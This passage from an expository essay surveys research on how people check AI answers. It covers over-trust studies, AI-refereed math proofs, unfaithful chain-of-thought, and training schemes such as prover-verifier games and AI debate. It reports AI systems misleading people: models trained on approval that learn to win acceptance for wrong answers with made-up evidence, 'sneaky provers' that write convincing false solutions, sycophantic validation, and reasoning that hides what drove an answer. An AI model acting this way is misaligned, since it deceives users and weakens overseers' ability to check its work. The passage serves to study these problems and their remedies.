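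Participants' own confidence was a poor guide too. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong.

### Longer answers and newer experiments

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) later reported a similar gap between right and wrong AI answers. People had to decide whether a language model's response was correct, and their estimated accuracy was 71 to 81 per cent for correct responses and 25 to 54 per cent for incorrect ones, depending on length. They did better overall with medium-length responses than with short ones, but long responses brought no comparable benefit. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking, since a short response may contain too little to check and a long one too much to read.

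*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a study of people answering questions with an assistant called Theta. They answered 67 per cent of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25 per cent when it was wrong. Their ratings of its justifications did not differ significantly between the two cases. Inconsistencies in Theta's explanations did affect the ratings, but not how often people answered correctly. Noticing a flaw in an explanation evidently doesn't always lead people to the right answer.

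People judge less accurately when the AI's answer is wrong than when it is right, but that gap overstates the harm done by wrong answers, because AI systems often fail on questions that people also find hard. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with no help scored 12 points lower on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong than on those it got right. To measure the harm, a study has to compare people who saw the AI's answers with people who had no AI help or a different kind.

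*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways for people to check AI-generated answers against a document: reading the full text, using a tool that found relevant passages, or reading an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Participants were about as accurate with the passages as with the full text, and faster. They were also quick with the AI explanations, but they trusted them too much and became less accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made this worse. Someone checking a chatbot's summary of a contract is therefore likely to find the relevant clause more useful than a second chatbot's opinion of the summary.

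### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

The wrong explanations in these studies were mostly ordinary mistakes. Other researchers have had AI systems argue for false claims, which shows how persuasive a false argument can be.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested feedback from GPT-3, already an old model when the study came out. The 589 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the feedback, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. The feedback was honest for some statements and deceptive for others.

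A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points. The explanations clearly made the deception worse, but the verdict alone accounted for most of the change in belief.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that this may be because false information is often more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it than away from it, so honest explanations could not change their ratings as much.

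Participants who scored well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were no better at resisting the deceptive explanations. But explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't support their verdicts. Non-experts can sometimes spot this flaw, just as they can see that "91 is odd" doesn't show that 91 is composite. When the reasons would support the verdict if they were true, the reader has to know whether they are true.

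Recent models can argue for falsehoods at length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards.

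The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for one, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for. The arguments against also had a large positive effect on what participants shared in mock social media posts, while the arguments for had little effect. These models were following instructions to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people, but they do show that feeling convinced by a chatbot is weak evidence that it is right.

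### What it costs an expert to check

An expert can often find the mistake in a convincing explanation, but doing so may take a lot of work. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, was open to anyone. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

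*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which 30 mathematicians formally refereed 39 solutions that four AI systems had written to ten problems. Two or three specialists in the relevant field read each solution at a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all 30 attended both days, the review took about a day and a half of expert time per solution. One of the systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, wrote its ten solutions for a total of $117.

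The editors judged 17 of the solutions essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, asked for major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. Some of the rejected solutions were openly incomplete, but others were written as full proofs.

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out the routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. A solution might cover that step with only the phrase "standard arguments", or with a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. A non-expert who checked a few of the easier steps would find them correct and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the rest of the solution was correct too.

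In a geometry problem that Larry Guth set, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove. It attributed this theorem to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such statement. All three referees noticed. A non-expert could have found the proposition in the paper, but would have needed to understand both statements to see that they were different.

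ChatGPT made another, subtler mistake in a probability problem. It cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The proof required the result to hold without exception. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

Clear writing did not reliably indicate a correct proof. One of the rejected solutions was mostly clear but omitted the most important step. For another problem, the solution that a referee called the most poorly written of the four had a correct argument. Even specialists could not always judge a solution quickly. The referees of one solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and spent a lot of time considering how to fill the gap in its proof.

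These systems date from May 2026, and newer models would probably pass more often, but a higher pass rate doesn't make the wrong proofs easier to identify. A formal proof in Lean would save referees most of this work, though someone would still have to check that the formal statement matched the problem.

### How the model says it got there

Referees who accept a proof know that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. When a user asks a chatbot "How did you work that out?", the answer is a claim about how the model reached its result, and that claim needs separate evidence.

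Sarkar's point about the New York lawyers applies here too, because the reply is just another output. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. A genuine explanation would have to draw on the model's training data, internal settings or calculations, which the model can't access as it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same message may improve the answer, but the explanation still isn't a report of the calculation.

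This argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. Reasoning models write out their working first and then produce the answer from text that includes it, so the working can affect the answer. But it may not mention everything else that did. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that are now old. The models were shown sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. This made them more likely to choose A on a new question, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. The problem has not gone away, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

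Fok and Weld argue that when a person only has to decide whether one answer is right, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation describes how the AI reached it. In the maze studies, the paths couldn't have described how an AI system found the exit, because there was no AI system, but people could still use them to check the answer. A complete list of the numbers inside a large model would describe the process accurately but be useless for checking the answer to a maze.

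Whether an explanation gives the model's actual reason matters more when the user wants to know what the model will do in other cases. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, and its explanation is that the applicant has too little in savings. The applicant can confirm that the bank requires $5,000 and that the account contains $3,000. This shows that the rejection was correct under the bank's rules, but not that the system rejected the application for that reason or that it would approve the same person with $6,000. The system might have rejected the application because of the applicant's postcode. To find out, the bank could resubmit the application with only the savings changed, and then with only the postcode changed.

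Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Users would then at least know that the arguments don't describe how the chatbot reached its answer. But Si and colleagues found that arguments on both sides can also lead people away from a correct answer.

### Forecasts, advice and value judgements

For some questions, no chatbot can provide a certificate that its answer is correct. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between intellective tasks, which have an answer that people can show to be correct, and judgemental tasks, which depend on values or taste. A task is intellective only if the people who couldn't solve it know enough to recognize a correct solution. Specialists may therefore be able to check a research proof that everyone else has to take on trust.

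People can't check a forecast against the outcome in time to decide whether to rely on it. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications. An AI system predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. It would be odd to say that the lender was right to trust the system about one borrower and wrong about the other, since the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the lender relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the system or the lender's own judgment. To answer that, the lender needs evidence of how reliable the system is.

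*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' expertise (including qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, and some of these sources work differently for AI systems.

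A track record may be the best evidence a non-expert has for deciding whether to trust a source. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens on the day. In one way, this is easier with AI systems, because researchers can ask a system thousands of forecasting questions and count how often it was right. If its probabilities are accurate, about 70 per cent of the events it gives a 70 per cent chance should happen.

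However, the record has to belong to the system the person is using. Companies replace their models every few months, and by the time a model has a record on real forecasts, it may no longer be available. Testing a new model on past events is faster, but its training data may include the outcomes. A good record on election results is also weak evidence that a model can predict whether a new medicine will have side effects, and nobody has a long record on events that are decades away.

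Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears if they all learned the same mistakes. Goldman's extreme example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once you know the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree if the first were wrong.

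Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to a question, and an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time answers "yes". If a second system is just as reliable and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the chance that the answer is right to 94 per cent. If the second system is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 80 per cent. If the second system agrees with 90 per cent of the first one's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to about 86 per cent.

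First Proof has an example of such shared errors. On another probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, based their proofs on the same kind of comparison theorem and estimate. Both cited published sources for these results, but the sources didn't contain them. The referees rejected both proofs and found a counterexample to the Los Angeles system's version of the theorem. That system was built on the same GPT-5.5 Pro model, so its agreement with ChatGPT was little independent evidence that the proofs were right. A system based on Google's Gemini failed on the same problem in a different way.

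Chatbots from different companies are partly independent, but they learn from many of the same books and websites, so several may repeat a mistake that is common on the web. Their agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often they make the same mistakes. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two chatbots give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one must be wrong. A non-expert can discover this in a minute, but still won't know which one to believe.

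Goldman's other sources of evidence don't help much more. A novice might try to judge experts by how quickly and smoothly they answer objections, though Goldman worried that people could be coached to answer this way. Chatbots answer nearly every objection quickly and smoothly. They have no careers to protect, but the companies that sell them have commercial interests, and training on human approval can reward answers that merely please people. Independent evaluators can assess chatbots' expertise, but their results cover only the tasks they have tested.

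Advice usually mixes several kinds of claim. If a chatbot recommends taking a job in another city, the salary and rents are facts that the user can look up. The claim that the employer will still be in business in five years is a forecast, for which the user might want a track record. Weighing a higher salary against living near one's parents is a value judgement, which the user can make better than the chatbot. Asking the chatbot to list these separately would let the user check the rents and see whether the recommendation depends on a preference they don't share.

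## Training models to write answers that are easier to check

Much of a chatbot's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that scored well. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, or on whether a person approves of it, training does not reward the model for making its mistakes easy to catch. Some researchers have therefore tried to reward legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader, human or machine, can tell whether a written solution is correct.

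### When only the final answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it whenever its final number was right. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

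In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), paid contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors with highly optimized solutions as with less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to be able to check.

That model is now old, but later reasoning models have shown similar habits. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning, then wrote a coherent final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Part of R1's illegibility may have come from the company that hosted it for the test. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 test with a different host and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with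 4.30 in the original.

People find raw reasoning hard to follow even when it makes sense. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate one of four kinds of text: R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short correct derivation produced by a program. The raw reasoning scored about 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether the steps were easy to follow, and the other texts scored at least 4.2. These ratings don't show whether anyone could find an error. When the researchers trained four small models on the texts, however, the raw reasoning produced the most accurate answers in three of them.

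*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures legibility by how well a model's reasoning helps weaker models solve the same problem. The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models about competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed the opening part of each to two small models and counted how often those models then finished the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate of the 12 ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But an accurate model can still write helpful reasoning, since the third most accurate ranked first.

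### When approval counts

Companies also train chatbots on human approval. People rate a sample of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training teaches a model to win approval for wrong answers.

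In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the story and decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

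| Task and reward | Judging errors before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

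Before training, the model's explanations sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, so people could spot the contradiction without knowing the story. After training, they consistently supported the wrong answer and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts, so the students had to rely on their tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the faults they missed.

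### Missing pages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the model in training received only about the first tenth of an average story. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 87 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

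Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original. They attribute the original result to the missing text. The new model or the step-by-step reasoning must have made some difference too, because when they ran the new model with shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

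Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the information to make the human evaluation realistic, although the original paper doesn't mention it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with people or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. So the original result still shows that people can become worse judges of a model after it trains against a grader that can't check its answers, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

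Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that training on approval can reward misleading people and that this has happened in products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user's claim to be God. One possible remedy is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) describes training on feedback that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome of the advice. This could help when advice leads to a purchase that soon disappoints, but not when the results take years to appear.

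### The prover–verifier game

Another approach is to train the grader along with the model. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a game between two neural networks, a powerful prover and a weaker verifier. The verifier tries to answer a question correctly. The prover always tries to make the verifier answer "yes", so it helps the verifier when "yes" is correct and tries to mislead it otherwise.

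In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Nobody had specified that coordinates should serve as certificates. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

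Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the question. The stable outcomes are then exactly the complete and sound ways of checking. If the prover commits first instead, the verifier can adapt to its strategy and use anything it reveals, so the prover does best by revealing nothing useful. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover.

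### One round with language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that write out solutions to arithmetic problems. Their verifier used about a thousandth of the computing power that had gone into the prover's initial training. One model played two kinds of prover, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover had to write incorrect ones that looked correct. Each round went as follows:

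1. The researchers collected solutions from the provers, half of them correct.
2. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The helpful prover trained to write correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover trained to write incorrect solutions that it scored highly.
4. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began again.

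Both models restarted from their initial state each round, so only the verifier's training data changed. Each new verifier trained on examples of the tricks that had fooled the previous one.

Let V(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x. Given a correct solution z₁ and an incorrect solution z₂, training increases log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. This rewards the verifier for scoring the correct solution well above the incorrect one.

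For the provers, let v be the verifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The theory requires a reward r(v, q) that meets two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
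- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem, including that one. The prover then earns:

| | Above-average score (V′ > 0) | Average or below (V′ ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|
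| Solution fits the role (q = 1) | V′ | −1 |
| Solution doesn't fit the role (q = 0) | −V′ | −1 |

The prover loses a point for an unconvincing solution, even if the solution fits its role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, as the theory requires, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers soon wrote in different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for mistakes.

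OpenAI gives an example of how the sneaky prover changed. In the question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover worked out that Shawna is 9 and her father 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover also made Shawna 9 but wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age should be three times Aliya's, not five.

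Verifiers became harder to fool as the rounds went on. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a model trained against a verifier that didn't keep learning was, after about 450 steps, scoring well by writing a single bracket or a long string of meaningless text.

The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote illegibly, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out that different training settings would have helped.

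### What people could judge

The main human test used 75 contractors, and the researchers discarded the data of four who did no better than chance. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, with no scratch paper or calculator. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training and made 15,983 judgements in all.

As the rounds went on, the judges assessed the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from before the game, although the prover now solved many more problems. The game thus avoided the decline in checkability that came with rewarding only correctness.

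The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people, given a minute for each solution, became less accurate from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but learning can't easily explain it, because it should have made people better at spotting mistakes.

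If the decline is real, it supports using a small model in place of a person, because the mistakes that fooled the verifier also fooled people. It also means the training produces a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so a company that released it would have to make sure nobody could switch it to the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that look for errors.

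### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. OpenAI puts it at half the accuracy gained by training only for right answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other model.

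Whether the gain in legibility justifies the loss of accuracy depends on the reader. Someone who accepts every answer is better off with the more accurate model, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The more legible model is better only for readers who catch enough of its mistakes and can then get the right answer some other way.

Training a model to write clearer solutions may not have to make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues had the prover solve the problem and explain it in the same text, so training it to be clearer for the verifier also changed how it worked out the answer. They suggest that one model could reason without having to be clear, and another could rewrite the result for readers. They also worry that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions.

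### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this division of labour. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the right answer so that it can avoid it.

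They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and a model with 1.5 billion as the verifier. These were old, small models even when the paper appeared. On 1,024 school arithmetic problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

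The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage. The ordinary game's prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be a main cause of its low score. That prover lost far more accuracy than the one Kirchner and colleagues trained.

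Kim and Lee also did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but such text can still be hard to check. Until somebody measures how well people judge the translations, it is unclear whether the method keeps the ease of checking that was supposed to justify the tax.

The solver was wrong 43 per cent of the time, and a faithful translator has to preserve those wrong answers. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator then produces the most convincing argument it can for the wrong answer, and only the verifier's skill can prevent that answer from being accepted. A user who received the translation without the verifier's score would have to find the mistake alone.

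### Where the labels come from

All of these games require problems whose answers the researchers already know. Without those answers, the researchers couldn't tell the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky prover's, or teach the verifier which solutions to prefer. School arithmetic problems have answer keys, unlike requests for advice about changing jobs. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write legibly about other questions, but they trained on one set of problems and did not test this.

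The labels also cover only the final answer. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, the label is "correct", and the verifier learns to score it highly. Such a solution would mislead a reader who wants to learn the method from it.

A hand-written checker can remove the need for a trained verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that prover–verifier games have mainly been used for training, and contrasts them with "self-proving models", in which a fixed, hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer when someone uses it. Such a verifier can be sound against every prover, as the ring of rivals is. But someone has to be able to write the checker, so the limits of certificates apply here too.

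### From school arithmetic to harder subjects

Like the students who tried the interactive formats, the contractors could have solved the arithmetic themselves. They were hurried readers rather than non-experts.

Researchers have begun to apply related methods outside mathematics. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extended the games to language models that check whether code is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines logic and coding tasks in which a model could earn a reward by declaring, without offering a certificate, that a statement follows from the given facts or that a program is correct. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. This suggests that a model may bluff partly because it can't produce the evidence. If so, teaching it to find certificates could help even without a reward for clear prose.

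*R2IF* (2026) describes a reward for clearer reasoning when a model chooses a software tool and decides what information to give it. Eight people each assessed five tasks and rated the resulting explanations about 4.8 for interpretability, compared with 2.9 for the best rival method. The raters didn't have to find mistakes. As with the self-contained arithmetic steps, good ratings don't show that they could have found them.

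Better writing may not help when the verifier lacks knowledge of the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses one language model to question another about its answer and then accept or reject that answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, the questioning model's verdicts were little better than chance because it lacked the necessary subject knowledge. If such a model served as the verifier in a training game, its scores would carry almost no information about which solutions were right. The prover would be in much the same position as the model that argued about stories to a grader that had never read them.

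## Interactive proofs and debate before a human judge

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes check a claim about it by asking questions to which they secretly know the answers. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind judge, but a friend says they are different colours. The judge shows the friend both balls, hides them, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. The judge then shows the balls again and asks whether they were swapped.

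A friend who can see the difference gets this right every time, while one who can't has to guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be almost certain that the friend sees a difference, even though the judge still can't see it.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A textbook chapter called *Interactive Proofs* has a similar example, in which someone who claims they can tell Coke from Pepsi must identify the two drinks correctly in 50 blind tastings.

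The test works only if the coin tosses are random and stay secret. If there is a mirror behind the judge, or if the judge swaps the balls every other round, a friend who can't tell the balls apart can still pass. For the same reason, a video of the test shouldn't convince anyone else, because the judge and the friend could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

The claim also has to be precise. Twenty correct answers show that the friend can tell the balls apart, but not that one is red and the other green, since the friend may have noticed a scratch on one of them. A patient can't test a chatbot's advice about a treatment this way, because the patient has no secret coin toss whose result the chatbot could work out only if the advice were right.

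### Two AI systems and one disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge a second expert instead. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, much like the defence lawyer in GraphTrials. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

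One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the range is 1 to 100, which contains 25 primes, but one AI system, the claimant, mistakes 91 for a prime and says there are 26. So that the judge doesn't have to test all 100 numbers, the claimant must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the other system, the challenger, picks the half with the wrong count. They keep splitting until only 91 is left for the judge to check.

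| Range in dispute | Claimant's count | Claimant's count for each half | Half the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 91 |

The judge has to check six small additions and whether 91 is prime, which the challenger can settle by pointing out that 7 × 13 = 91. The claimant could hide the extra prime somewhere else, but the counts for the two halves must add up to the previous count, so at least one of them will be wrong. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits are enough.

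In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a judge has to read to settle a debate. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to one wrong step. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs only 23 bits, of which 20 locate the step, two give its inputs and one gives its result.

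A debate like this follows a single line of argument, and a debater caught in one error loses even if everything else they said was right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving point after the opponent exposes the misleading one.

They also meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once trained, a system could answer questions without debate. Its users would then have no argument to judge and would have to trust that the training had worked.

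### What perfect debaters could settle

With a written proof, a prover can convince a quick checker of any true claim in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate. The answer to a question q is "yes" if there is a proof x that the judge H accepts: ∃x H(q, x). If a challenger may reply with y, the prover needs an x that the judge accepts whatever the reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange adds another "there is" (∃) and another "for every" (∀).

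Irving and colleagues show that when the number of exchanges can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, and specialists believe it is much larger than either. It also includes counting problems like the one about primes, and the problem of working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

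Debate can therefore handle claims that may have no short certificate, such as the claim that a group of people cannot be split into three teams without putting rivals together. The challenger wins by showing a split that keeps rivals apart. If the challenger would always find such a split if one existed, its failure to show one proves that none exists.

However, the theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, no matter how much computing that takes. When a real AI system fails to produce a split, it may just not have searched long enough. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that whether debate works with real systems and people is an empirical question.

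Their own first experiment was modest and used a program as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it, while the judge saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels. That result depended on making the lying debater commit to one wrong digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer to suit the pixels, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

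### When human judgement is part of the calculation

In a single-prover interactive proof, a quick checker asks one all-powerful prover random questions. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that such a checker can also verify any claim in PSPACE, which might seem to make the second debater unnecessary.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains that Shamir's method needs a precise mathematical definition of what is to be checked. Whether a contract clause is fair, or means what the parties intended, depends instead on what a competent person would decide. A procedure can ask that person for a verdict but can't break the verdict down into simpler steps. When a calculation includes such verdicts, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general, but two competing debaters can still get the right result.

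Doubly-efficient debate treats human opinions as scarce and keeps the number it needs below a fixed limit, however long the argument is. A lawyer judging a debate about an AI-written contract, for example, would read only a few disputed sentences, even if the contract were ten times as long. If solving the problem takes T steps of computing, the honest debater needs about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method also allows for people who don't always give the same verdict on the same sentence.

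In return, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check line by line if they had the time. They also have to predict accurately what people would say about each line. This works better for analysing a contract than for an experienced doctor's judgement, because the doctor may be right about a patient without being able to write down every reason.

### A flaw that neither side can find

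Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as the debaters, mostly on physics questions with surprising answers. They found that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose mistake the honest debater could not find. They called such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

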